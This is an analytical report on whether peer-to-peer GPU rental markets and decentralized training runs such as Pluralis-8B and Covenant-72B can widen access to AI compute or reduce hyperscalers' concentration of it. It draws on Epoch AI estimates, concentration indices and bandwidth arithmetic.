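# Whether peer-to-peer GPU markets can counter the concentration of AI compute

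## What peer-to-peer GPU markets are and what is claimed for them

A peer-to-peer GPU market is an online platform where many independent owners rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, to strangers. The owner, or host, might be a hobbyist with one gaming PC or a firm with a whole data centre. The renter might be a student, a start-up or a large company. Some of these markets keep their accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, while others are ordinary companies. Advocates hope for two different things: that people who lack computing power, or compute, can get it through these markets, and that the few companies that own most of it will lose some of their hold over AI.

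### Why AI needs so many GPUs

Engineers designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to draw images for games. Drawing means doing the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. This design also suits AI models, which consist of billions of numbers called parameters. Running a model means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous batches. Each multiplication or addition is called a FLOP.

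Training sets a model's parameters. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens then takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre GPU that the industry uses as a standard of comparison, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on this kind of work. At that rate, training would take about 33,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour), or almost four years on a single H100. A thousand H100s could finish in a day and a half, but only if they exchange results constantly. Work like this is called tightly coupled, and the links between the chips matter as well as the chips.

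Fine-tuning briefly continues training a model that someone else has trained, using specialized material. For 100 million tokens of material such as legal documents, the same calculation gives a little over three GPU-hours. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Requests are independent, so separate machines can answer them without exchanging anything. Inference is therefore loosely coupled, at least while the model fits on one machine. Outsiders can do both kinds of work because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models.

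Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second and an RTX 4090, a gaming card, about 660 trillion, so the 4090 counts as a third of an H100. The measure leaves out memory (24 gigabytes on the 4090, 80 on the H100) and the speed of the connections between chips. Three 4090s in three different houses therefore count as one H100-equivalent, even though an H100 can do many things they can't.

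### One rental, from listing to finished job

Suppose a renter takes that three-hour fine-tuning job to Vast.ai, a marketplace run by a single company. A host has already installed Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's software, opened network ports on the router, and published an offer with a price and an end date. Vast.ai automatically tests the machine and gives it a reliability score, which starts at 60% and rises as the machine stays online. The renter deposits at least $5, filters the offers by chip, price and location, and picks one. The terms are then fixed, so the host can raise the price only for later customers and has to keep the machine running until the contract's end date.

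Vast.ai's software then starts a container, a walled-off software environment with sole use of the rented GPUs, on the host's machine. The renter connects over the internet, copies in the model and the documents, runs the job, copies out the result and deletes the container. Vast.ai charges by the second. Renters who want to pay less can bid for an interruptible rental, which pauses whenever somebody outbids them or pays the full rate.

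Hosts on Vast.ai earn $2.15 to $4.00 or more per GPU-hour for an H100 or its successor, the H200, and $0.30 to $0.60 for an RTX 5090 gaming card, according to *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (Team Vast, 2026). Renters typically pay about 25% more than the host earns. At the lowest H100 rate, the job costs the renter about $9, of which Vast.ai keeps a fifth. The renter also pays for time spent loading the model and recovering from mistakes, so the total will be somewhat higher.

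### Companies, blockchains, resellers and volunteers

Salad, based in Utah, is another company-run market like Vast.ai. It specializes in gamers' machines and lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (2026). Two newcomers, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, want to use idle home computers for inference on smaller open models, and neither is aiming at the largest workloads.

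On Akash, a blockchain-based market, a renter posts a request on the blockchain with a maximum price. Providers have about five minutes to bid, and the price is fixed once the renter accepts a bid. The blockchain holds the renter's deposit in escrow and releases a small part of it to the provider roughly every six seconds. In the worked example in Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a renter deposits 5 units of a credit pegged to the dollar, runs a job for 8.3 hours at a cost of 4.25, and gets 0.75 back. The blockchain handles the contract and payments, while the computing happens on the provider's hardware.

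The "peers" are not necessarily private individuals either. Akash Network's *Core Concepts* defines a provider as a data centre. Akash does differ from Vast.ai in letting holders of its digital token vote on decisions. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reported that in the vote that closed on 2 November 2026, 97.3% backed moving the token to Solana, a larger blockchain. Moving the marketplace will take a separate vote. Another well-known market, io.net, already uses Solana.

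Prime Intellect's compute marketplace is closer to a reseller. It owns no data centres, but lists GPUs from many providers, including conventional clouds, in one place. It also handles set-up and billing, and takes a margin, according to *Prime Compute Meta-Cloud Marketplace*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Customers can rent anything from a single machine to a cluster of 256 GPUs. This is convenient, but it can also mean renting from an ordinary data-centre company through Prime Intellect.

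Volunteer computing is older than all of these and pays nothing. Projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home persuaded people to lend millions of home computers to science. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that because nobody was paid, nobody had a financial motive to cheat. A paid host can profit by running a smaller, cheaper model than the one the renter asked for, and checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it.

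Lin and Zhang's remedy is to hold back each host's pay for a while and recheck a few jobs at random. Let *p* be the chance that a recheck falls on a given job, *d* the chance that a recheck exposes a cheat, *E* the pay held back, *B* any deposit, and *g* the gain from cheating on that job. Cheating has no expected profit so long as

*p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*.

A host that completes 2,000 jobs a day, with a week's pay held back, stands to lose the pay for 14,000 jobs. If cheating gains at most one job's pay and *d* is 0.9, rechecking about one job in 12,600 is enough to deter it. But checks can also flag honest hosts, because two machines can give slightly different answers to the same question even when neither host cheats. If honest hosts will tolerate losing 1% of their income to such errors, the checks can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. Lin and Zhang leave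 open whether checks can be that accurate across a mix of different GPUs.

### What the advocates say

Lin, who works for an AI company in Beijing, and Zhang, of Tsinghua University, make a more modest case. They argue that access to compute determines how far individual developers, small teams, and schools and firms in regions with few resources can take part in AI, while designers' workstations and gamers' PCs stand idle for much of the day. They propose starting with work that fits on one home GPU and can wait a few seconds, such as labelling data or translating and summarizing documents, rather than competing with the large data centres straight away.

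*We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (2026), by the brothers David and Daniil Liberman, both former product directors at Snap, compares AI with social networks. In their account, Meta owned the layer beneath Snap and so could copy its best feature and win. They argue that compute is the equivalent layer in AI and that a handful of hyperscalers control it. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. The Libermans argue that an open network would limit what any of these companies can demand, even without outcompeting them, because its existence "makes the hyperscalers optional". They have a commercial interest in this argument, since they created Gonka, the decentralized compute network they offer as the remedy. Gonka is designed for inference, so it does not address one of their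 complaints, that a start-up without a cloud contract cannot *train* models.

Jake Brukhman makes the most ambitious claims. Brukhman (2025), in *For the U.S. to maintain tech supremacy, it must embrace decentralization*, described developers of decentralized alternatives as the entrepreneurs best placed to counteract Big Tech's dominance. By July 2026, Brukhman had gone further, arguing in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) that decentralized AI will outgrow what either the United States or China can provide, much as the personal computer overtook the mainframe. Brukhman cites two models that independent owners trained together over the internet, and claims that such training is catching up with the data centres. Brukhman also argues that if contributors earn a return, open AI no longer needs a rich company willing to lose money on it.

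Brukhman founded and runs CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. A note under the 2026 article discloses that CoinFund has stakes in decentralized AI infrastructure but does not name them. One is in Pluralis, the company behind one of the two training runs. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, announced that CoinFund was co-leading the company's seed round. *Around the Block*, a CoinFund podcast episode, also lists Prime Intellect in the firm's portfolio. These investments do not make the article's argument wrong.

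Brukhman cites Google DeepMind's work on decentralized training as evidence, but it may count against the argument. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains that "decentralized" can describe either thousands of small owners pooling spare machines or one giant company linking its own sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Learning to train across several of its own data centres would make Google stronger.

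### Two claims and seven premises

Two claims about these markets are easy to confuse. The access claim is that the markets let people who lack compute get a useful amount of it. The counterweight claim is that they reduce the power that comes from owning or controlling most AI compute.

A peer-to-peer market can give people more compute without reducing concentration. If one company has 1,000 GPUs and everybody else has 10 in use between them, a market that brings another 10 idle GPUs into use doubles what everybody else has. That may be all that matters to a student finishing a thesis, but if the company buys another 1,000 GPUs in the same year, the ratio is still 100 to 1. The Libermans would reply that the ratio doesn't matter, because what limits a powerful seller is whether its customers can leave. That is a fair reply, but it needs its own argument, since the student's extra compute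 doesn't show that the company's customers can leave. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Vance-Law and Bligen, 2026), a sympathetic report for the Decentralization Research Center, also separates access from concentration. It finds that alternatives can work without matching the most advanced models, but that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated.

Laid out in full, the advocates' case has seven premises.

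1. AI compute is concentrated in a way that matters. A large share is not enough by itself; its owners must be able to do something with it, such as dictate terms, turn customers away or build what nobody else can.
2. These markets can gather enough capacity of the right kind. Scattered gaming cards may be fine for inference and useless for a job that needs a frontier cluster, one of the largest groups of AI chips, joined by fast links and run as one machine.
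3. It is cheaper once all costs are counted. What counts is the effective cost, meaning the price of a unit of *finished* work after interruptions, slower hardware and repeated work.
4. Those who are shut out can use it for what they lack, whether in universities and start-ups or in poorer countries. A cheap GPU-hour does little for someone whose real shortage is data, trained staff or reliable electricity.
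5. Control of the markets is itself dispersed. Lin and Zhang distinguish four powers: owning the compute, keeping the records, judging the work and releasing the money. A market can spread the ownership over thousands of hosts while one company keeps the other three.
6. Widely held modest compute limits the largest holders, either because their customers gain somewhere else to go or because the small owners together rival them.
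7. The added risk of misuse does not outweigh the gain. Brukhman counts it as a strength that nobody can sanction or seize a network of millions of machines. The same property would protect a renter whom the authorities had good reason to stop.

The access claim depends on modest versions of premises 2, 3 and 4, namely that there are enough suitable GPUs, at a low enough effective cost, for people who can use them. It can hold even if one company controls the market, provided that company keeps serving those people. The counterweight claim depends on all of the first six premises. How strong premise 2 must be depends on the advocate, since inference is enough for the Libermans' version, while Brukhman's requires training on a scale that rivals the largest data centres. Premise 7 doesn't affect whether either claim is true, but the case for governments or universities supporting these markets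 also depends on it.

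## What is concentrated, and how much

The advocates' first premise is that AI compute is concentrated in a way that matters. Concentration can be measured by who makes the chips, who owns them, who has access to them by contract, or who has the largest single cluster, and a different company leads on each measure. Nvidia supplies the most AI chips, and Google owns the most. OpenAI probably had access to the most at the end of 2025, though it owned almost none. SpaceX owns the largest AI data centre.

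Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so most of the figures below are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that bases them on company accounts, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres.

### Who makes the chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of them, or about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google, which designs chips called TPUs for its own data centres, accounted for almost 4 million.

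Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates such totals for Nvidia by using average prices to convert the company's reported revenue into chip counts. For the last quarter of 2024, this gives about 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval from 580,000 to 797,000. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain because the evidence is mostly indirect. The data cover only dedicated AI chips, so the totals exclude the gaming cards that many hosts rent out.

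Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips, but other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Venkat Somala, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, as the bottlenecks on production in 2025. Even Nvidia's largest customers had to wait for supply from the same few factories.

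### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

To estimate who owns the chips from sales figures, the researchers divide Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia tells investors that the hyperscalers bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate how that half splits among the five, and Epoch AI checks the split against what each company says it spends on equipment. The researchers assign all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them, which is why the five can own 71% of the total while buying only about half of what Nvidia sells.

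Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even where outside investors hold part of the legal title, and it counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company rather than the tenant. The remaining owners include neoclouds, which are newer companies that own data centres and rent out GPUs. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud. The remaining owners also include national projects, research laboratories and ordinary firms that prefer to keep their own machines.

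The 71% figure could easily be off by several percentage points. An earlier version of the estimate put the five's share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The trend may also be turning, since Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

The amount of compute outside the five has grown even as its share of the world's stock has fallen. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Over that period the share outside the five fell from 37% to 29%, so the amount outside them grew about sixfold. That growth supports the access claim, but the counterweight claim depends on the share and is weakened by its decline.

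### Who has the use of them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in ownership figures because cloud companies own virtually all the chips the two labs use. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts that reserve the chips for its exclusive use. It spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Buying the same capacity at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100, would have cost over $40 billion before paying for servers or buildings. Newer chips are cheaper for their speed, so the actual cost would have been lower, but a lab with fast-growing revenue can still rent far more than it could buy. It can therefore lead in AI while owning almost no chips, although the owners regain some leverage whenever the lab needs more capacity or a contract ends.

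Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives a figure for each lab. It lists xAI as SpaceXAI because xAI had become part of SpaceX.

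| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The last column uses a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, rather than 20 million, because delivered chips can't run until they are installed. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

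The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total but 51% of the smaller one. Whether their share is under half therefore depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. The lower share looks more likely, since CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for 22% of the larger total or 30% of the smaller one, in line with the May estimate.

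Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its lab, DeepMind, could use only part of them. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search and advertising. DeepMind may therefore have had less compute than OpenAI.

The labs' share has probably risen since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Worldwide sales of new computing capacity are growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

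The May article gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Within five years, they have about 80%. According to the article, growth on this scale probably can't continue unless AI transforms the economy, so the example is not a forecast. But it shows how a few tenants could come to dominate the use of compute without any change in who owns it.

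### Who has the largest site

Some work needs many chips in one place, so a company's biggest site can matter more than its total holdings. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and when Cottier varied the data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

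In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* named SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. Yet at the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the world's total. Oracle, the smallest of the five hyperscalers, owned about twice as many.

SpaceX doesn't keep all of this capacity for itself either. In 2026 it agreed to rent some to Anthropic, which builds competing models. The deal covers all of the older Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

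### Putting a number on it

Economists often sum up concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives large shares disproportionate weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a hundred equal companies score 100 × 1² = 100. US competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

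Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for each of the five. The figures below are those estimates, rounded and divided by a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
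| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Everyone else | 5.75 | 28.75% | 0 to 139 |

The five hyperscalers contribute 1,239 points to the ownership index. The other owners add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and 139 points if they are as large as they can be without overtaking Oracle (five with 5% each and one with 3.75%). The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, which counts as only moderately concentrated. The same calculation for chip suppliers gives about 4,600 from Nvidia and Google alone, more than twice the threshold for "highly concentrated".

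Suppose a peer-to-peer market adds new compute equal to 1% of the world's total, owned by thousands of hosts. That is 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 600,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, ten times the number of consumer GPUs that Salad lists as active each day. The world total rises from 20 million to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so every existing share shrinks to 99.0% of what it was, and every squared share to 98.0%. The hyperscalers' 1,239 points become 1,215. The hosts are so small that they add almost nothing, and even if one company owned the whole pool, it would add only one point.

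A drop of 24 points is about 2%, and this is the favourable case, in which none of the cards were already counted. If the pool consists of H100s that small data centres already own, the index doesn't move, because listing a chip on a market doesn't change its owner. Pulling the hyperscalers' contribution below 1,000 would take about 2.3 million new H100-equivalents owned by small holders, roughly what Meta owns, or nearly seven million RTX 4090s. The world's stock tripled in 2025, growing by 200,000 H100-equivalents about every five and a half days.

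But the index is meant for companies that sell the same thing to the same customers, and AI compute as a whole isn't like that. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps about half of its compute for itself. Concentration among the companies that rent out GPUs could be higher or lower than 1,240, and nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate it.

### What the owners can do with it

Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Network World, argues that hyperscalers can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" because their customers have no alternative. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, but this is weak evidence of pricing power. Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI, and prices would also rise in a market of many small owners if demand grew faster than chip production.

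The large compute owners don't seem to refuse service to each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has signed cloud deals with OpenAI and Meta, all of which compete with Google's own AI lab. OpenAI added Amazon as a supplier in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave in April. An owner that turned such customers away would lose billions of dollars to a rival.

This is the best reply to the premise, but it relies on the experience of customers who spend billions. A start-up that wants eight GPUs for a month can't play Google off against Amazon in the same way. It may also be unable to get them even if no provider refuses it service, because a large lab may have reserved the capacity years in advance.

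The evidence for lock-in is stronger. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud services. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out were among the causes. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over digital markets against both companies. It covered cloud services in general, such as storage and databases, so the results may not carry over fully to GPU rental. The findings also both support and weaken the advocates' case, because a customer who would have to pay to move data from Amazon to Google would also have to pay to move it to a host on Vast.ai.

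Even the largest cloud customers face some lock-in. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, committed the labs to spending much of the money they received on the investors' own clouds. The staff warned that this could make switching harder, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Both labs have since signed up more suppliers, which suggests that the deals were less restrictive than they appeared, at least for customers of that size.

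Premise 1 therefore holds, though in a narrower form than advocates usually claim. Ownership is concentrated enough to leave ordinary customers with little bargaining power, but no single hyperscaler can set terms for the whole market. In chip supply, one company comes much closer to having that power.

### Renting leaves the makers where they were

A rental market can change who uses existing chips, and over time it might change who finds them worth buying, but it doesn't add a new chip supplier. When a gamer rents out an RTX 5090 overnight, a stranger can use a chip that would have sat idle. The gamer still owns the card, and Nvidia has already been paid for it. If renting pays well enough for the gamer to buy a second card, Nvidia makes another sale.

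Peer-to-peer markets may depend on Nvidia more than the hyperscalers do. Vast.ai's hosts must install Nvidia's drivers before they can list a machine, and the researchers who might rent from them overwhelmingly use Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, counts the chips mentioned in AI papers in its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the mentions projected for 2026, well above its 65% share of the world's computing power. Most of the gap comes from Google and Amazon, which were rich enough to design their own chips. The two companies have done the most so far to reduce dependence on Nvidia, but they are also among the largest owners of AI compute.

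## Scattered GPUs and a single cluster

Premise 2 is that peer-to-peer markets can gather enough capacity of the right kind. A pool's aggregate capacity is the combined speed of all its machines. Its usable capacity is the part of that speed that goes into finishing a given job, so it depends on the kind of job. For loosely coupled work the two are close, since a thousand cards answering separate requests get through about a thousand times as much as one card. For tightly coupled work, usable capacity falls below aggregate capacity because every card keeps stopping to wait for results from the others, and slower links mean longer waits.

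### A million gaming cards

A market that signed up a million RTX 4090s, each in a different home, would have about 333,000 H100-equivalents, counting each card as a third of an H100. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, had about 300,000. A million 4090s with 24 gigabytes each also have the same total memory as 300,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

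But no single card has much memory. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters. Storing it at two bytes per parameter takes 1,342 gigabytes, which would fill 56 of these cards, and training it takes several times more memory.

Slow connections between scattered GPUs are a bigger problem. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs inside one data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (0.0075 gigabytes) per second, thousands of times slower than the link between two servers.

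Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way. Every node (a participating machine or group of machines) keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter. The nodes average their gradients, all make the same adjustment, and move on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million:

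14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (63 × 10⁶) ≈ 235,000 updates

For each update, a node has to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter:

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

Multiplying the two gives about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Adding more GPUs wouldn't help, because the time depends on the speed of each node's connection. The example also favors the gaming cards, since it assumes that each node can hold the whole model.

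### Cutting the traffic

Nobody trains over the internet this way. Researchers have found several ways to send less, and most of them can be combined.

The best known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. All nodes start with the same copy of the model, and each trains alone for many steps. Each node then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the start of the round and sends only that difference. The nodes average the differences, apply the result to the shared copy, and start another round. Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could go 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would cut 235,000 exchanges to 470, which would still take almost 11 years at 8.3 days each.

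The next saving comes from making each exchange smaller. Quantization rounds the numbers off, and going from 32 bits to 4 would bring the 11 years down to about 16 months. Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out altogether. Covenant-72B, a language model whose training finished in early 2026, relied on both, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues explain in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Out of every block of 4,096 numbers, a node sends only the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

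(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

An update therefore shrinks 146-fold. The node keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so a small but persistent signal is eventually sent. Covenant's nodes trained for 30 steps between exchanges. Together with the compression, this cut traffic more than 4,000-fold.

A node can also keep training while it sends part of the model, instead of waiting for the transfer to finish. A later version called Streaming DiLoCo does this and sends the data as 4-bit numbers, so it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of the ordinary method.

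These methods all require every node to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out gaming cards for anything large. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each node only a few of the model's layers. A node receives the output of the layers before it, does its calculations and passes the result on, and corrections later travel back along the same route. This method suits larger models better, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the data a node has to send but quadruples the calculations it has to do, which leaves more time to send the data.

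Pluralis, the start-up where Avraham and colleagues work, used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. For a 4,096-token passage, each stage would normally send the next one 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits. At 200 megabits per second that takes over three seconds, while a typical node does its calculation in about 0.3 seconds. Pluralis therefore designed the layers so that the 5,120 numbers for each token can always be rebuilt from about 51, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Several nodes hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average a random 5% of their parameters in the background.

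### What the savings cost

When nodes train separately they drift apart, and averaging only partly makes up for it. Epoch AI cites tests in which moving from one DiLoCo node to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 nodes need

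1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

times as much. That is a long way to extend a curve from eight nodes, and Epoch AI offers the sixfold figure only as a naive estimate.

For a given amount of hardware, Pluralis-8B processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a conventional H100 cluster. It learned almost as well as a reference model trained on a cluster, but Avraham and colleagues used the same compression for the reference model, so the comparison leaves out any harm from compression. They also stopped training the reference model after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

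These numbers give a very rough estimate of the usable capacity of the million gaming cards. If the cards were split into 10,000 groups of 100, each group would have enough combined memory to train a model of perhaps 150 billion parameters. Taking 63% of the 333,000 H100-equivalents gives 210,000, and dividing that by six leaves 35,000. The pool would therefore be worth about a tenth of its nominal size for this job.

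Even that assumes all the cards could join. Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed. It also estimated that a node must be able to send and receive about 113 megabits per second, nearly twice the typical home upload speed. The machines that joined had a median of 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 703-megabit connection. Few gaming PCs come close to that, so many of these "consumer GPUs" were probably in servers.

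Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power. It also kept four nodes in each of the five middle stages, which would bring its share to about 56% if they were of the same type. The run showed that training can continue while strangers' machines come and go (nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days), but not that it can do without a large, stable core owned by the organizer.

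### Covenant-72B

The largest completed run is still Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.75 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained on up to 14 nodes in 2024. INTELLECT-1's organizers chose the participants, whereas anyone could join Covenant without approval. A validator checked whether each contribution improved the model's predictions, and the Bittensor blockchain handled the rewards.

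Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and the open research model K2. The table also includes INTELLECT-1. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
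| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant performs roughly as well as the cluster-trained models, even though LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant was better than both cluster-trained models at following instructions but worse than K2 at school mathematics, scoring 63.9% against K2's 79.0%. However, as the newsletter Import AI noted in *ImportAI 449*, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Matching it in 2026 shows that the method works at this size but doesn't put Covenant near the best current models.

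The run also lost little time to communication. In each round, the participants, or peers, trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. The reported connection speeds, 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, seem too slow for this. A compressed update is about 16 gigabits, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers would take ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the limits apply to each of a peer's eight GPUs separately. A peer would then need about 4 gigabits per second of download capacity, far more than most homes have.

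The design also scales poorly because each peer downloads every other peer's update. With 1,000 peers instead of 20, each would download about 50 times as much data.

### "Open to anyone"

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described Covenant's participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. But Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Steffen Cruz, who works on a rival project on the same blockchain, put the rental price at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 for a 30-day month, and concluded in *Orion-100B* that "almost no one can join".

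Cruz has a competing system to promote, but the point is valid. Covenant was open in the sense that nobody needed permission to join, which helps a company with spare servers that an organizer might otherwise turn away. A student with one gaming card would still have to rent a server first. If most peers rented their servers from cloud companies, the run combined machines that data centres already owned and added no new owners of compute. Lidin and colleagues don't report who owned the machines.

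The organizers accepted contributions from at most 20 peers per round, and the average was 16.9. That average amounts to about 135 B200s at a time, or a little over 300 H100-equivalents.

### What came next

In April 2026, the team behind Covenant left Bittensor after a dispute over who controlled the network, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Their successors renamed the project Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter run for May, which would have produced a model 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz reported the plan about four weeks before the run was due.

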